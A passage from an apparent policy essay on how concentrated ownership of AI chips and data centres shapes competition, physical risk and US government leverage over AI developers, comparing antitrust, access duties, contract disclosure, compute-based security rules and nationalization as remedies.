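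Competition among the large owners is still strong by some measures. Anthropic owned almost no chips, yet its revenue reached $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, up 1,300% from a year earlier. Its main suppliers include Google, a direct competitor. Anthropic could hardly have grown this much if owners shut out rival developers. But it found its suppliers early and accepted their money and terms. A company starting today would have to compete for chips with customers that have already reserved hundreds of billions of dollars' worth.

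A few big sites are also easier to inspect. Epoch AI can use satellite images and permits to follow construction at the largest campuses, but could not do this for thousands of server rooms. An owner with one large campus can afford guards, background checks and specialists in protecting model weights. But an attack, a power failure or a mistake at one site affects more people. Chen and colleagues expect fewer than ten regions to account for nearly two thirds of the six technology companies' data-centre demand in 2030, so a regional blackout or drought could affect several owners at once.

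### Government power over the companies

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Export-control law lets the department require a licence before a company gives foreigners access to certain technology. A company that sells a model online in many countries may have to withdraw it from everyone if it can't reliably separate foreigners from its other customers.

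An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government early access to new models, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the result is, in practice, a licensing system.

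The US government had power over Anthropic without owning any of its computers. Concentration increased that power, because officials had only one company to instruct. They could not have recalled an open-weight model that thousands of people had already copied. Export controls also affect who owns chips. Official sales of Nvidia chips to China paused after the government tightened its rules, and China's share of the world's AI computing capacity has fallen.

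This power could stop a dangerous model quickly. A president could also use it to punish a company for its politics or to help a competitor, and 19 days is too short for courts to decide most cases. The risk is greater for a company that also needs federal land, contracts or permits. OpenAI's campus at Portsmouth, for example, depends on a federal lease, and the Commerce Department is due to own part of the campus's power supply. A company in that position may comply with a request that the government has no legal power to enforce.

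### Comparing the remedies

**Antitrust.** The clearest use of antitrust law is to block mergers. When two firms merge, the HHI rises by twice the product of their market shares. Under the 2023 guidelines, regulators presume that a merger is harmful if it gives one firm more than 30% of the market and raises the index by more than 100 points. If Google bought another chip owner with an 11.5% share, it would have 36.5% of the market and the index would rise by 575 points, exceeding both thresholds. The Justice Department is also asking whether Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, would let Nvidia control an important distribution point, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). But most ties between AI companies are leases, guarantees and minority stakes, which leave the index unchanged.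 Regulators can challenge contracts that shut out competitors, though such cases often take years.

**Access duties.** The government could require cloud companies to serve competitors on the same terms as their own laboratories. There is a precedent in electricity, where FERC has required utilities since 1996 to carry rivals' power over their transmission lines on equal terms. But a transmission line carries the same product for everyone, while AI customers want different chips, networks and contract lengths. Someone would also have to decide which customers wait when every GPU is busy. It seems more practical to require only that a cloud company give a year's notice before ending its contract with a large customer it competes with. That would have protected Anthropic better than 90 days' notice, although SpaceX might have asked for a higher price in return.

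Investors and regulators can't judge how a failure would spread if they don't know who owes what to whom. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which were named by both sides. Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, a cloud company that its prospectus never mentioned. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7 billion. Much of what is known about Anthropic became public only because it wanted to sell shares. A standard form could require large developers and their suppliers to report minimum payments, guarantees, shareholdings and termination rights. This would cost little compared with the sums involved. It would not prevent bad deals, but lenders could see them before financing more buildings.

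Biden's rules on protecting and testing models covered only data centres on federal land, so companies could have avoided them by building elsewhere. A rule based on the amount of computing would be harder to avoid. It could require a company to keep secure records of its largest training runs and to have several people approve any change to how a powerful model follows instructions. Such a rule would address the danger of a secret takeover more directly than antitrust does, since breaking one company into three would leave each with a leader who could misuse its models. The rule would also give officials more ways to pressure a company, so an inspector with some independence from the White House would be safer than one who reports to it.

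Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that the two companies may never be profitable but employ talented scientists and make useful products. Public ownership would let them serve people who could not pay a commercial price. The markets had not rejected Anthropic by November 2026, when investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as it offered. If they later did and the government took over the company, it would have to renegotiate Anthropic's supply contracts or take on commitments of at least $475 billion, about 180 times what the task force on public research computing proposed to spend over six years. Nationalization would also put the models, the power to regulate them and the armed forces under one president. Buying more computers for universities would give the public some independent capacity without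 the danger of concentrating power in this way.
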